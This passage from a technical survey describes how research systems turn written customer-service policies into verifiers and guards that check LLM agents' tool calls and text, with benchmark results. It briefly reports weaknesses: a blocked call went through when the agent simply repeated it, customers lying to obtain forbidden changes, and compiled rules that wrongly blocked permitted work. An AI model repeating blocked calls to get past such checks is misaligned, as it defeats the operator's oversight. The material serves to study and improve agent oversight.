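PolicyGuide is Kang and colleagues' system, which checks an agent at every customer turn. It splits the policy into steps but leaves the agent in charge of the conversation. Before deployment, GPT 5.4 converts the policy and the list of tools into a graph. Each node represents one step of the procedure, such as asking for a user ID, looking up a record, choosing a branch or authorising a state-changing call, and has a condition that the trace must satisfy. The airline graph has 158 nodes, the retail graph 104 and the telecom graph 127.

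Before the agent replies to a customer, a verifier model reads the conversation, the policy and the graph. It updates the list of open requests and, for each one, moves forward from its recorded position in the graph to the first condition that the trace does not yet satisfy. The agent then receives that missing step as its next instruction. The customer's words can establish a choice or consent, but only a tool result can establish a fact such as a fare class. Ordinary code, rather than the verifier model, stores each position between turns.

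In one airline task, the customer names a flight from New York to Los Angeles and the agent tries to book it immediately. PolicyGuide first directs the agent to ask for the user ID and then load the customer's profile. On later turns, it takes the agent through passenger details, flight search, payment, baggage, insurance and a final summary for the customer to confirm. It authorises the booking only after all these steps.

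Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with an agent that had no verifier and with *PolicyGuard*, their earlier verifier for state-changing calls. GPT 5.4 was both the agent and the verifier. The table shows pass^4 scores.

| Domain | No verifier | *PolicyGuard* | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

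The large gain came in telecom, which has by far the most requirements about the order of steps. In retail, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, and PolicyGuide's lead over *PolicyGuard* in the airline domain is also within the margin of error. A map therefore seems worth using mainly for procedures in which one step must follow the result of another. PolicyGuide also helped when customers lied to obtain forbidden changes. On 20 such airline tasks, attacks succeeded in 8.7% of trials with PolicyGuide and 20% without a verifier.

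Giving the map directly to the agent was much less effective than giving it to a verifier. On the 40 telecom tasks where the verifier with the map reached a pass^4 of 67.5%, an agent with the map in its own instructions reached 32.5%, and an agent with neither map nor verifier reached 25%. In retail, giving the agent the map without a verifier reduced pass^4 from 57.5% to 35%. An agent that is already managing a conversation apparently struggles to keep track of a long procedure as well.

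The extra supervision made conversations take about 5.5 to 5.8 times as long and added $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of each. It also introduced errors. Of 18 telecom runs that ended in the wrong state, ten failed because the agent followed the verifier's instruction to transfer the customer to a human, although the policy allowed a repair. PolicyGuide also blocks only the first unauthorised call after each customer message. When the researchers forced the agent to repeat a blocked call immediately, the call went through in all 13 tests, so a company that handles refunds would need a stricter block.

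### Recovering steps from a free trace

interwhen, the system that Bhat and colleagues used for the refund check, does not tell the model what steps to take. It monitors one trace and works as follows:

1. A program watches the text as the model writes and waits for a suitable place to check it. In the puzzle experiments, this came after every 40 blank lines. In agent tasks, tool calls and their results serve as the markers.
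2. The program copies the trace up to that point into a separate run of the same model, called a fork, and asks it for the values that the verifier needs. For a maze, these include the current position, the direction of each move and the number of turns so far. The original run continues and never receives this request.
3. Code checks the values while the original run is still writing. If a necessary value is missing, the verdict is undecided and the model carries on.
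4. If the code finds a violation, the program stops the original run and deletes everything after the point where it made the copy. It adds a message that explains the error, and the model resumes from there.
5. The program allows five such corrections. After that, it returns "No solution" in place of an answer that has failed its checks.

Suppose the fork outputs a move from row 2 to row 3 of a maze, but the grid has a wall between them. By the time the check finishes, the original run may have planned six more moves from the impossible position. interwhen deletes all six so the model does not build on them, but keeps the earlier reasoning. Tree of Thoughts would have developed several alternative paths from the start, whereas interwhen starts a new attempt only after it finds an error.

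State-changing calls, such as issuing a refund, are the exception to parallel checking. Each one waits until its checks have finished, because a refund can't be undone by deleting text, as a bad line of reasoning can. Tool calls make extraction easier because a simple program can read the tool's name and arguments. A language model is needed only to extract the values that the customer mentions in conversation.

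The overhead varies with the task. On the Game of 24, where interwhen stops the model as soon as a fork produces a correct expression, it used 62% as many tokens as an ordinary attempt. On SpatialMap, which asks about the relative positions of places, it used 153% as many. In principle, a trace without errors takes no longer than usual, since the checks run alongside it. But Bhat and colleagues did not report timings, because their experiments shared servers and the delays depended on what else was running.

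### What step checks added on the puzzles

Bhat and colleagues tested whether checking the steps helps by comparing interwhen with a version that applied the same verifiers only to the final answer. Both used Qwen3-30B and allowed up to four attempts.

| Task | What the code checks | No verifier | Answer only | Steps and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Moves and turns against the grid | 88.5% | 88.8% | 97.9% |
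| SpatialMap | Claims about position against the description | 74.7% | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Game of 24 | Arithmetic and use of the four numbers | 95.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | Assignments against the clues | 79.2% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Verina, writing code | Whether a program in Lean compiles | 56.1% | 64.0% | 76.5% |

The benefit of checking steps depends on how much the answer alone reveals. In the Game of 24, the answer is an expression that code can evaluate completely, so both versions reach the same accuracy, but checking the steps uses 69% as many tokens as an ordinary attempt, compared with 106% for the answer-only version. In Maze, the answer is one of four letters, so a verifier has very little to test. The answer-only version used no more tokens than a single unchecked attempt, so it must almost never have rejected an answer and asked for another. Policy work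 is closer to Maze, because a correct final database reveals little about whether the agent looked up the booking date.

Most of the improvement on Maze came from the first correction. Bhat and colleagues replayed the saved traces and measured the probability the model assigned to the right letter just before and after each message from the verifier. The first message raised the average from 0.40 to 0.88. Later messages added less, partly because the model was already more likely to be right by then.

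Errors in extraction were rare. Of about 12,000 states recovered from Maze traces, five were wrong and another 15 were missing. In the agent tasks, the researchers found no errors in 14,587 tool calls, or in 398 values that a small model extracted from customers' messages. With only 398 values checked, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, and the values were mostly simple ones such as phone numbers and countries. It is harder to extract whether a customer has agreed to a charge, because that requires interpretation.

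### Why real policies are harder

A maze puzzle gives the verifier everything it needs, because the grid shows every wall, the rules have one meaning and nobody has a reason to lie. At a service desk, a customer may misreport how he paid. Even if the verifier extracts every value from the trace perfectly, it can still wrongly pass a step that relies on his claim, because the claim is in the trace. The designer therefore has to specify where each value may come from as well as what it is.

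Mistakes are also harder to roll back in a conversation. interwhen can delete an impossible move before anyone relies on it, but once an agent has told a customer that a fee is refundable, the customer has read the message. A service desk would have to hold each message until the checks finish, as interwhen does with state-changing calls, so customers would wait longer for replies.

A check returns undecided when a value it needs is missing. In a puzzle, the model can reasonably continue, because the value may appear a few lines later and a mistake wastes only some text. Just before a refund, however, continuing is dangerous. If the agent never looked up the original payment method, the refund check has nothing to compare, returns undecided and lets the call through. Rabinovich and colleagues found this kind of near miss in airline traces. A separate rule could require the lookup, or the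 designer could block every state-changing call while any rule that applies to it is undecided. The second option blocks more legitimate calls, but in the refund case the agent can clear the block with a single lookup.

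## Turning a written policy into code that checks tool calls

Code can easily block a refund until the agent has looked up the payment method, but someone has to write that check. Kang and colleagues count 28 requirements in the retail policy, and an engineer who codes them all by hand has to revisit the work whenever the company changes its rules. Several research groups now have a language model do most of the translation before deployment. The resulting code checks calls without consulting the model, which makes the checks fast and repeatable, but if the model misreads a sentence, the same mistake affects every conversation. Much of the effort therefore goes into finding bad rules before they reach a customer.

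### From a sentence to a function

The systems differ in detail, but the work usually follows this order. The example is again the refund rule for cancelled orders.

1. Split the policy into clauses. A program cuts the document into sentences or list items and keeps the heading above each one, because a sentence about refunds means one thing under cancellations and another under returns.
2. Extract a rule from each clause. A language model restates the sentence as a condition: the account that receives the refund must be the account that paid for the order.
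3. Bind the rule to tools. This rule applies to the call that cancels an order. Returns need a separate rule.
4. Decide which facts the rule may read. The order number and refund account come from the call, and the original payment method comes from the order record. What the customer remembers about how he paid doesn't count.
5. Run the check before the call, while a mistake is still harmless.
6. Return the reason for a block, so that the agent can correct the call or do the step it missed.

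Bhat and colleagues name their version of this check check_refund_mode. A finished function can be very short:

```python
def check_refund_mode(call, orders_looked_up):
    order = orders_looked_up.get(call["order_id"])
    if order is None:
        return "undecided", "Look up the order before cancelling it."
    if call["refund_target"] != order["payment_source"]:
        return "violated", "Refund the payment method used for this order."
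    return "satisfied", ""
```

Here orders_looked_up holds only records that the agent's own lookups returned. Suppose the customer paid by credit card and the agent tries to send the refund to a gift card. The function returns "violated", the program withholds the call, and the agent receives the message instead of the cancellation result. If the program lets calls through only when the function returns "satisfied", an agent that skipped the lookup gets a message telling it to do the lookup.

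For τ²-bench, Bhat and colleagues prompted a model to write one Python function per policy rule. Each function receives the tool's name, its arguments and the conversation so far, and returns true or false with a reason. It can't return "undecided", so it must return true or false even when a record is missing. The policy doesn't specify which, so unless the prompt does, the model's code determines whether an unverified refund goes through.

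### A fixed list of conditions

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that gives the model much less freedom. The model proposes rules in a fixed form instead of writing code. Each rule contains the tools to guard, a condition and the policy sentence the rule is based on. The model must choose the condition from a list people prepared in advance. The list for the three τ²-bench domains has 34 entries, such as "the cabin is basic economy" and "the user is not authenticated", and ordinary code evaluates each one.

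The compiler makes four passes over a policy:

1. PARSE splits the document into clauses and records the section each came from.
2. EXTRACT is the only pass that uses a language model, in this case the open model Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. For each clause, the model completes the phrase "block when" with a condition from the list. It does this five times for the whole policy, and the compiler later discards proposals that too few of the runs agree on.
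3. RESOLVE compares each candidate rule with the list of tools and repairs or rejects rules that could not work. It uses two tables, one showing which tools can clear each condition and the other showing which arguments each condition reads.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences and a log of every repair and rejection.

When the model could word rules freely, it sometimes reversed them, so they blocked what the policy permitted. With the fixed phrase, the model can only choose a condition, and the compiler works out the type of rule from it. Yu and colleagues found no reversals in that domain after this change.

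A rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition holds. The two behave differently when a fact is missing. A prohibition would block a refund when the refund account differs from the paying account. If the agent never looked up the order, the check would find no difference and the refund would go through. A precondition would block the refund until the two accounts match, so a missing record would stop the call. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for consent and authorisation.

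During a conversation, the program that enforces the rules, called the gate, collects facts from tool results and the customer's messages. It ignores the agent's own statements, so an agent can't satisfy the consent rule by writing that the customer agreed. Each yes from the customer covers only one attempt at a state-changing call. In one airline run, a customer confirmed a booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the agent's second attempt because the first had used up the customer's yes. The agent could have asked again, but it apologised and transferred the customer to a human. Treating a retry as a new decision is a defensible reading of the policy, but in this case it prevented a booking the customer had already approved.

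### What happened to the candidate rules

The compiler reduced the candidate rules from 79 to 10 for the airline and from 53 to 5 for retail. Most of the reduction is harmless because five runs over the same document produce many copies of each rule.

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rejected for a structural defect | 24 | 2 |
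| Rejected for too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

A rule has a structural defect if it names real tools but cannot work as written. The compiler also repaired five candidates with such defects in each domain. Counting these and the rejected candidates, 29 of the 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of the 53 retail candidates (13%) were defective. Eleven of the rejected airline candidates applied to every tool, and the compiler had no way to narrow them down. Eight depended on an argument that the guarded tool doesn't have. Another five required something that no airline tool can provide, such as authentication. The five repaired airline candidates required the customer's consent for lookups and calculations, such as checking a flight's status.

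The most damaging defect came from the retail requirement to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated. But a retail agent can authenticate a customer only by calling find_user_id_by_email or find_user_id_by_name_zip, and the rule blocked both. As a result, no retail conversation could have got past its first step.

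RESOLVE finds this mistake by checking whether any of the tools that the rule guards can clear the condition "not authenticated", and it removes those tools from the rule. The repaired rule guards ten tools, including those that retrieve a customer's profile and orders, and no longer blocks the two login tools. The mistake appeared in four of the 53 retail candidates, and the compiler repaired all four before the gate enforced anything.

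These checks are still needed when a stronger model compiles the policy. Yu and colleagues also compiled the airline policy with a frontier model, for $1.02. Six of the 91 candidate rules depended on an argument that the tool lacked. The model also produced a rule requiring authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could be used. The airline has no authentication tool, so the rule would have refused every call. The gate repeats most of the structural checks when it loads a set of rules, and it dropped this rule.

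To measure what the checks contribute, Yu and colleagues drew a new pool of candidates and compiled it with and without the checks. Without any checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have functioned, whereas all of them could with the full set. However, RESOLVE examines rules one at a time, so two rules can both pass even if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. The agent then can't satisfy either rule.

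### Replaying rules on old conversations

A rule can pass every structural check and still be the opposite of the policy. Before a telecom agent sends a payment request, it must check that the bill is overdue. The compiler turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed the checks because the condition was on the list, the tool existed and the arguments matched.

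Yu and colleagues caught a reversed rule by replaying recorded conversations from an agent that had worked without a gate. A program steps through each conversation, collects the facts the gate would have had at each point, and records whether each rule would have refused the next call. It then considers only the conversations in which the agent completed its task. A sound rule should refuse few of the calls in these conversations, while a reversed rule will refuse nearly all of them. The replay needs no language model and no new test cases.

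The faulty rule refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The compiler had also applied it to resume_line, the tool that reactivates a suspended line, where it refused none of 44 calls. Deleting the rule would have removed a useful check on reactivation, so the right repair was to stop applying it to payment requests. The 49 requests came from 49 of the 96 successful runs, so if the rule had gone live, it would have blocked a necessary step in about half of the conversations that the agent could otherwise have completed.

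Any company with stored transcripts can easily run the replay test, but there is little evidence for it so far. The only fault it has caught is the telecom rule, which is also what led Yu and colleagues to build the test. They flag a rule when it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, a threshold they chose knowing that the telecom rule had refused 47 of 49. No rule in the airline or retail domains reached that threshold. A refusal may also be correct, because a successful run can contain violations that the benchmark missed, so the engineer has to read the transcripts to find out.

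The test can also miss a rule that wrongly blocks only some calls. The compiler turned the sentence that basic economy flights cannot be modified into a rule against any use of the tool that updates a reservation's flights. Agents also use this tool to change the cabin on unchanged flights, which the policy allows even for basic economy. Yu and colleagues found at least four false blocks of this kind. Replay showed that the gate would have refused 31 of the 43 calls to this tool in successful runs, which was still below the test's threshold. Comparing the compiled rules with the hand-written airline rules didn't reveal the mistake either. The hand-written rules also refused all 228 of the recorded calls that the compiled rules refused, because the person who wrote them had made the same mistake about cabins.

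### How many violations remained

Scoring the gate with its own rules would have been circular, so Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of reference clauses by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. They measured compliance by checking every state-changing call against these clauses. Gemma 4 was the agent in each case.

| | State-changing calls | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
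| Airline, with gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
| Retail, with gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

The high starting rates depend partly on reading the consent rule as requiring a separate yes for each change. If one yes may cover several changes that the agent announced together, the rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%. With the gate they are 2.6% and 5.3%, so the gate still prevents most violations.

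In the airline domain, the gate also made the agent act far less often. It blocked 226 attempts, and the agent completed about a third as many changes as before. The agent's average success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, but the right response to 24 of the 50 airline tasks is to refuse the request, so an agent that never changed anything could score close to 48%. Under the same rules, Meta's Llama 3.3 made only 28 changes in 250 runs, and its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. Refusing may well be an improvement for an agent this unreliable, but the score is weak evidence that the gate helped it do its job.

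The retail result is more persuasive. The number of changes barely fell, from 611 to 582, while violations fell by almost four fifths. The success rate went from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that chance could explain.

But the original retail measurement missed many violations. The reference set originally had nine retail clauses, and the code for two of them was incomplete, including the one on where a refund may go. Yu and colleagues asked a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to review a sample of 160 calls from both domains, then settled factual disagreements by checking the transcripts. The review found a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card, and two cases in which an agent exchanged an item for itself. When they added two clauses to catch these faults and recalculated, the violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. The two faults accounted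 for 21 of the 40 remaining violations. The compiled retail rules covered neither, though the refund rule takes six lines of code to check.

The reference clauses leave out some of the policy's requirements. They check whether the customer said yes, but not whether the agent first listed the details of the change, as the policy requires. Claude also flagged 14 calls under clauses that the reference set lacks, including changes of origin or destination and cancellations for reasons the insurance doesn't cover. The compiler found candidate rules in only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve retail sections. The airline's 2.6% violation rate therefore covers only 16 clauses, whereas Kang and colleagues counted 43 requirements in the policy. One clause can cover several requirements, so the gap is smaller than those numbers suggest.

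### What people still have to prepare

NOMOS requires a written policy, a list of conditions, code to evaluate each condition and the two tables that RESOLVE uses. People have to prepare everything except the policy once per domain, and preparing some of the conditions involves most of the difficulty of interpreting the policy. For example, cancellation_ineligible holds when none of four grounds for cancelling applies: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. Whoever prepared that condition had already worked out what the policy paragraph meant, so the language model only had to match the paragraph to the condition's name.

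The airline agent succeeded in 47.6% of runs when the gate used rules compiled by Gemma 4, 46.4% with the frontier model's rules, and 42.8% with the hand-written reference rules. A small model running on a company's own computers therefore seems good enough for the matching. The comparison doesn't test whether it could also write the conditions. Yu and colleagues published every rule they enforced, but the code behind the conditions is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect how the gate recognises a yes.

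Someone also has to read the compiled rules, because a model may mistake a working instruction for a company rule. One of the five retail rules comes from a sentence that tells the agent to collect all the items to be changed into a list before making the call. The compiler applied it to the two tools that take such a list. It does no obvious harm there, but the refund rule is missing from the compiled set.

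### Generated code and logical rules

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM Research system in which the model writes the code. ToolGuard turns a policy document into a separate piece of guard code for each tool, which runs before the agent calls that tool. According to Yu and colleagues, a model first writes examples of calls that comply with the policy and calls that violate it. The system turns these examples into tests and regenerates the code until it passes. For the refund rule, one test might cancel an order paid by credit card and refund the card, which the code must allow. Another might send the refund to a gift card, which the code must block.

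This approach needs no list of conditions, so it can express rules that nobody anticipated. The tests catch many ordinary programming errors, but they are much less useful against a misreading of the policy, because the model can make the same mistake in both the tests and the code. If it treats a gift card as always acceptable, it will write a test that requires the gift-card refund to go through, and code with the same fault will pass. Zwerdling and colleagues guarded against this with a separate suite of 61 hand-written tests. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a commercial version of ToolGuard in which developers type in policies, generate the guard code once and reuse it in later runs.

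Guard code can only check the information it receives. In Kang and colleagues' tests for *PolicyGuard*, ToolGuard's guards received no conversation history, so they could not check whether a customer had agreed to anything. The same group's *PolicyGuide* describes ToolGuard as able to use the history, so whether the guards receive it may depend on the version or the set-up.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write rules in Datalog, a logical language that grew out of database queries. Their system, FORGE, first circulated under the name PCAS. It records messages, tool calls and tool results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. Before each action, it combines the recorded facts with the rules and works out whether any rule denies the action. A denial always overrides a permission, and where no rule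 applies, the system follows a default that the company chooses. With made-up names for the facts, the refund rule could look like this:

```
Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, order), RefundTo(a, account), not PaidWith(order, account).
```

The rule blocks action a if it cancels an order and sends the refund to some account, and no record shows that this account paid for the order. Datalog treats any fact that it can't derive as false, so if the agent never looked up the order, there is no PaidWith fact and the rule blocks the refund. A rule that denied the refund when a different account paid would let it through, because that condition would also be false with the record missing. The two rules sound alike in English, so it is worth testing every rule on a conversation where the lookup is missing.

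The graph is useful for rules about earlier events. A rule can require that a manager's approval be among the events leading up to a call, even if the approval passed through several other agents. This is harder to express in a function that receives only a single call.

FORGE's weak point in customer service is interpreting language. Datalog can process the fact that a customer consented, but something else has to establish that fact from the customer's words. According to Kang and colleagues, the published airline policy does this by searching messages for words from a hand-made list. A list containing "yes" and "go ahead" would miss "that works for me" and cause a false block. It would also accept "yes, but take off the insurance first", which leads to a false pass if the agent leaves the insurance on. Palumbo and colleagues allow a rule to call a trained classifier instead, though the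 verdict is then only as reliable as the classifier. Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the number of successful trials from 52 to 88 out of 90. Those trials covered only six selected airline and retail tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well keyword lists work across a whole policy.

### When the policy leaves something out

The faults described so far arose in translating the policy into code. Bhat and colleagues' telecom experiments show what happens when the policy document itself is incomplete. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the telecom policy and the technical support procedure and had it write the checks for interwhen, which took about 35,000 tokens and cost about $2. A person compared each of the 20 policy rules with the model's formal statement of it and found no mismatches. Bhat and colleagues also produced a version in Lean with proofs that the code matches those statements.

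They then added checks in stages, using Qwen3-30B as the agent and averaging scores over four trials. Solo mode is the benchmark's variant without a customer.

| Checks in use | Solo mode | With a simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 25% |
| Rules from the policy | 42% | 41% |
| Plus rules mined from traces | 71% | not reported |
| Plus a check derived from the task's prompt | 88% | 55% |

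In solo mode, the rules from the policy account for 10 of the 56 percentage points gained. The rules mined from traces added 29 points, and the check derived from the prompt added 17.

Bhat and colleagues found the additional rules by reading traces in which the agent had gone wrong. In their example, the written policy allows an agent to add at most 2 GB of extra data to a customer's mobile plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. An agent that added 1 GB would have passed a check based on the policy and still failed the task. The researchers changed the rule to "exactly 2 GB" and had the model generate the checks again.

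The check derived from the prompt catches an agent that fixes one problem but misses the next, even if it hasn't broken any rule. A small, 3-billion-parameter model lists the tool calls needed to fulfil the customer's request, and the system checks that the agent has made them all before it finishes. Without the other checks, this one raised the score only from 32% to 39%, so it isn't simply giving the agent the answers.

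### How much of the gain belongs to the benchmark

Bhat and colleagues took some care not to fit their checks to the benchmark. They read traces from only ten tasks in its training split, added the missing rules to the policy text and never edited the generated code by hand. They write that the evaluation tasks were separate from these ten, but their results cover 114 tasks, the size of the benchmark's entire standard telecom set, so a small overlap is hard to rule out. Ten tasks are less than 9% of 114, though, so an overlap could explain only a small part of the 29-point gain.

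Even with the tasks kept separate, the mined rules may work very well on new tasks from this benchmark but hardly at all for another telephone company, because all the telecom tasks share one policy, one set of tools and one way of grading. An unwritten expectation that shows up in ten of them, such as the 2 GB refill, probably applies to many others.

The comparison also mixes two changes, because the unaided agent worked from the original policy while the checks enforced a corrected one. Some of the 29 points may come from the correction, and an agent that read the corrected policy might gain them without any checks. The published comparisons don't test the unaided agent with the corrected policy, which would show how much the checks add. They probably account for some of the gain, since in Kang and colleagues' telecom experiments a map of the procedure helped much more when a verifier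 used it than when it was in the agent's own instructions.

The gains are not specific to one agent. With the same telecom checks in solo mode, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 47% to 84% and GPT-5.4 Mini from 72% to 95%. In retail, combining rules from the policy and from traces raised Qwen3-30B from 34% to 45%, a much smaller gain than the same combination produced in telecom. Solo-mode results also overstate how well the check derived from the prompt would work with real customers, because the agent has the whole problem in writing from the start, while a real customer may mention a second problem only after the agent has solved the first.

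Task scores measure compliance only indirectly. Bhat and colleagues also measured compliance with two telecom rules that code can judge completely from the logs, and found that it rose from 62% to 100%. Two rules are a small sample, and rules of this kind are the ones that code handles best.

Mining traces is still sensible, provided that the policy's owner approves each new rule. A pattern in old conversations may be a real requirement that nobody wrote down, or a workaround that managers would like to stop. In the 2 GB case, the owner would have to say whether customers should always receive the full amount or whether the grader was wrong to insist on it. Until then, the second row of the table is the best guide to what a company can expect from translating its policy as written. It shows a gain of 10 points in solo mode and 17 with a simulated customer.

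## Proving that a check matches its rule

A generated check can be wrong because the model misinterpreted the policy or because the code is faulty. Tests catch either mistake only in the cases someone thought to try. Formal methods, which prove mathematically how a program behaves, can rule out faulty code for every possible input. They cannot rule out a misinterpretation, but they can reduce how much a person has to read to find one.

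### A specification, a check and a proof

The method has three parts: a specification that states the rule in logic, an implementation that runs during the conversation, and a proof that the two agree on every input. Lean, the proof assistant used in mathematics, is also a programming language, so one file can hold all three. An SMT solver, such as Z3, takes a set of logical constraints and finds values that satisfy them all, shows that none exist, or stops without an answer.

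Take the retail rule on returns, which allows a refund to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. If t is the account that receives the refund, p is the account that paid and G is the set of the customer's gift cards, the rule is

refund allowed ⇔ t = p or t ∈ G

An invented Lean version looks like this:

```lean
def AllowedRefund (t p : String) (G : List String) : Prop :=
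  t = p ∨ t ∈ G

def checkRefund (t p : String) (G : List String) : Bool :=
  t == p || G.contains t

theorem check_correct (t p : String) (G : List String) :
    checkRefund t p G = true ↔ AllowedRefund t p G := by
  simp [checkRefund, AllowedRefund]
```

AllowedRefund is the specification and checkRefund is the code that runs. According to the theorem, the check returns true exactly when the specification holds. If the programmer had typed "and" (&&) instead of "or" (||), the theorem would be false and Lean would reject the file. An engineer using an SMT solver would instead ask it for an input on which the specification and the check give different results. If the solver shows that none exists, the check matches the specification.

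For a rule this short, the proof adds little, because the check is as easy to read as the specification. A proof is more useful when the code is much longer than the rule, for example when the code has to search a long history of events.

In the Lean variant of interwhen, a frontier model writes the specification, the check and the proof in turn, and revises them until Lean accepts the result. A person then only has to compare the specifications with the policy. On the telecom tasks in solo mode, Qwen3-30B succeeded in 32.2% of attempts without checks, 83.8% with the Lean checks and 87.7% with Python checks that a person had validated. It used 12% more tokens with the Lean checks than without checks, and 3% fewer with the Python checks.

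The Lean and Python versions differed by about 18 successes in 456 attempts (four trials of 114 tasks), which could be chance. Bhat and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a model can produce proved checks that work about as well as hand-validated ones. Both versions also relied on the small model to list the calls each task required, and no proof covers that list.

### Rules about earlier events

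Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a system that checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean before the call runs. The policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. A permit puts a call in a class the agent may make, and the system denies any call without one. A requirement is a further condition, such as the customer's confirmation. A prohibition blocks a call even if the customer has agreed to it. The system combines the rules that apply to a call in one formula:

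allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no error occurs)

A broad permit can't override a failed requirement, so an engineer can add a requirement later without rewriting the permits.

Many conditions concern what has already happened, and LeanGuard has three operators for them:

- **ONCE** means that a matching event occurred earlier, for example that the agent has read the order's status.
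- **SINCE** means that a condition has held continuously since some earlier event, for example that nobody has changed the order since the customer confirmed its cancellation.
- **PREVIOUS** means that a condition held at the preceding relevant event, for example that the last attempt to charge this card failed.

An engineer can restrict each operator to a time window or to events that concern the same customer or order. In simplified form, the requirements for cancelling order o include

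ONCE(agent read the status of o) ∧ (o is pending) ∧ (customer confirmed this cancellation)

Suppose a customer has two orders, and the agent reads the status of one and then tries to cancel the other. This rule blocks the call because the agent has never read the status of the second order. A rule that only required the agent to have read any order would allow the cancellation.

The last term of the admission formula handles missing evidence. Datalog counts a missing fact as false, which can let a forbidden call through. LeanGuard treats a missing value, such as an absent fare class, as an error, and it denies the call on any error.

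Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every policy and every history, LeanGuard's decision matches the logical meaning of the formula and its operators. Lean checks this proof when an engineer builds the policy, so calls don't have to wait for a new proof. However, the proof assumes that the basic conditions are evaluated correctly. If the code for "o is pending" gives a wrong answer, LeanGuard's decision may be wrong even though it combines the answers correctly. interwhen's proofs cover the individual checks instead.

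For τ²-bench, a language model drafted the policies for all three domains, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them by hand. The corrected policies contain 45 rules for the agent's 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. They are short enough for a careful reviewer to read in full, but they cover only the parts of the written policies that a check on tool calls can enforce.

### What the guard blocked and what it cost

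Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. Each model attempted each task once without a guard, once with a guard that reported only that a call had not run, and once with a guard that also returned the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer for confirmation".

| | No guard | Guard | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed something | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
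| Task success, all domains | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Task success, retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Task success, airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Task success, telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| Conversations a model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the researchers counted forbidden calls with the same formal policy that does the blocking. A working guard would score zero even if the policy were badly wrong. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of NOMOS by writing separate reference clauses. The count of 33 forbidden calls is still useful as a description of unguarded agents. Those calls came from 28 of 1,390 conversations, and the true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not check consent in the recordings.

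The judge's verdicts test the guard better because the judge compared the agent's calls with the benchmark's written policy. But the judge was the largest of the five Qwen models, so some of the conversations it graded were its own, and the researchers found mistakes in its verdicts. The fall from 9.7% to 6.5% is therefore only a rough estimate of the improvement.

The overall loss of task success was small enough to be chance when the guard gave feedback, but not when it only denied the call. In retail, however, success fell by about eight points under both versions of the guard. One possible cause is a retail rule that allows only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's policy. That rule and an overly strict telecom rule were the only reason for 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls. Sankar and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. The proof could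 not have shown that either rule was too strict, because the guard applied both exactly as written.

Feedback helped agents recover from denied actions, but recovery was still rare. Agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action after 9.1% of denials with feedback, compared with 5.5% of denials without it.

Lean can also help find a permitted version of a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues replayed the blocked calls and had a program try small edits, such as another payment method, until it could prove that the policy allowed one. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 calls that failed because of a wrong argument, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of these, the edit sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the experiment, so the agents never received the corrections. A live system would still have to ask the customer, who may not want the return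 if the refund can't go where they asked.

### Checking what the agent tells the customer

A guard on tool calls cannot stop an agent from giving a customer false information. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks that try to make agents cause harm. In the 289 attacks that succeeded despite the guard, LeanGuard allowed no state-changing calls. The harm was in the agent's text, such as a wrong bill amount or a false statement about policy.

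Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, examine this kind of text. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

1. A language model splits the policy into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules. A program then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing.
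2. A person can review the rules, either in formal notation or in structured English. The software points out contradictory rules and unused variables, and it can generate test cases. This review is optional.
3. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the exchange into premises and conclusions. "Your flight was cancelled, so you can have a refund" has the cancellation as its premise and the right to a refund as its conclusion.
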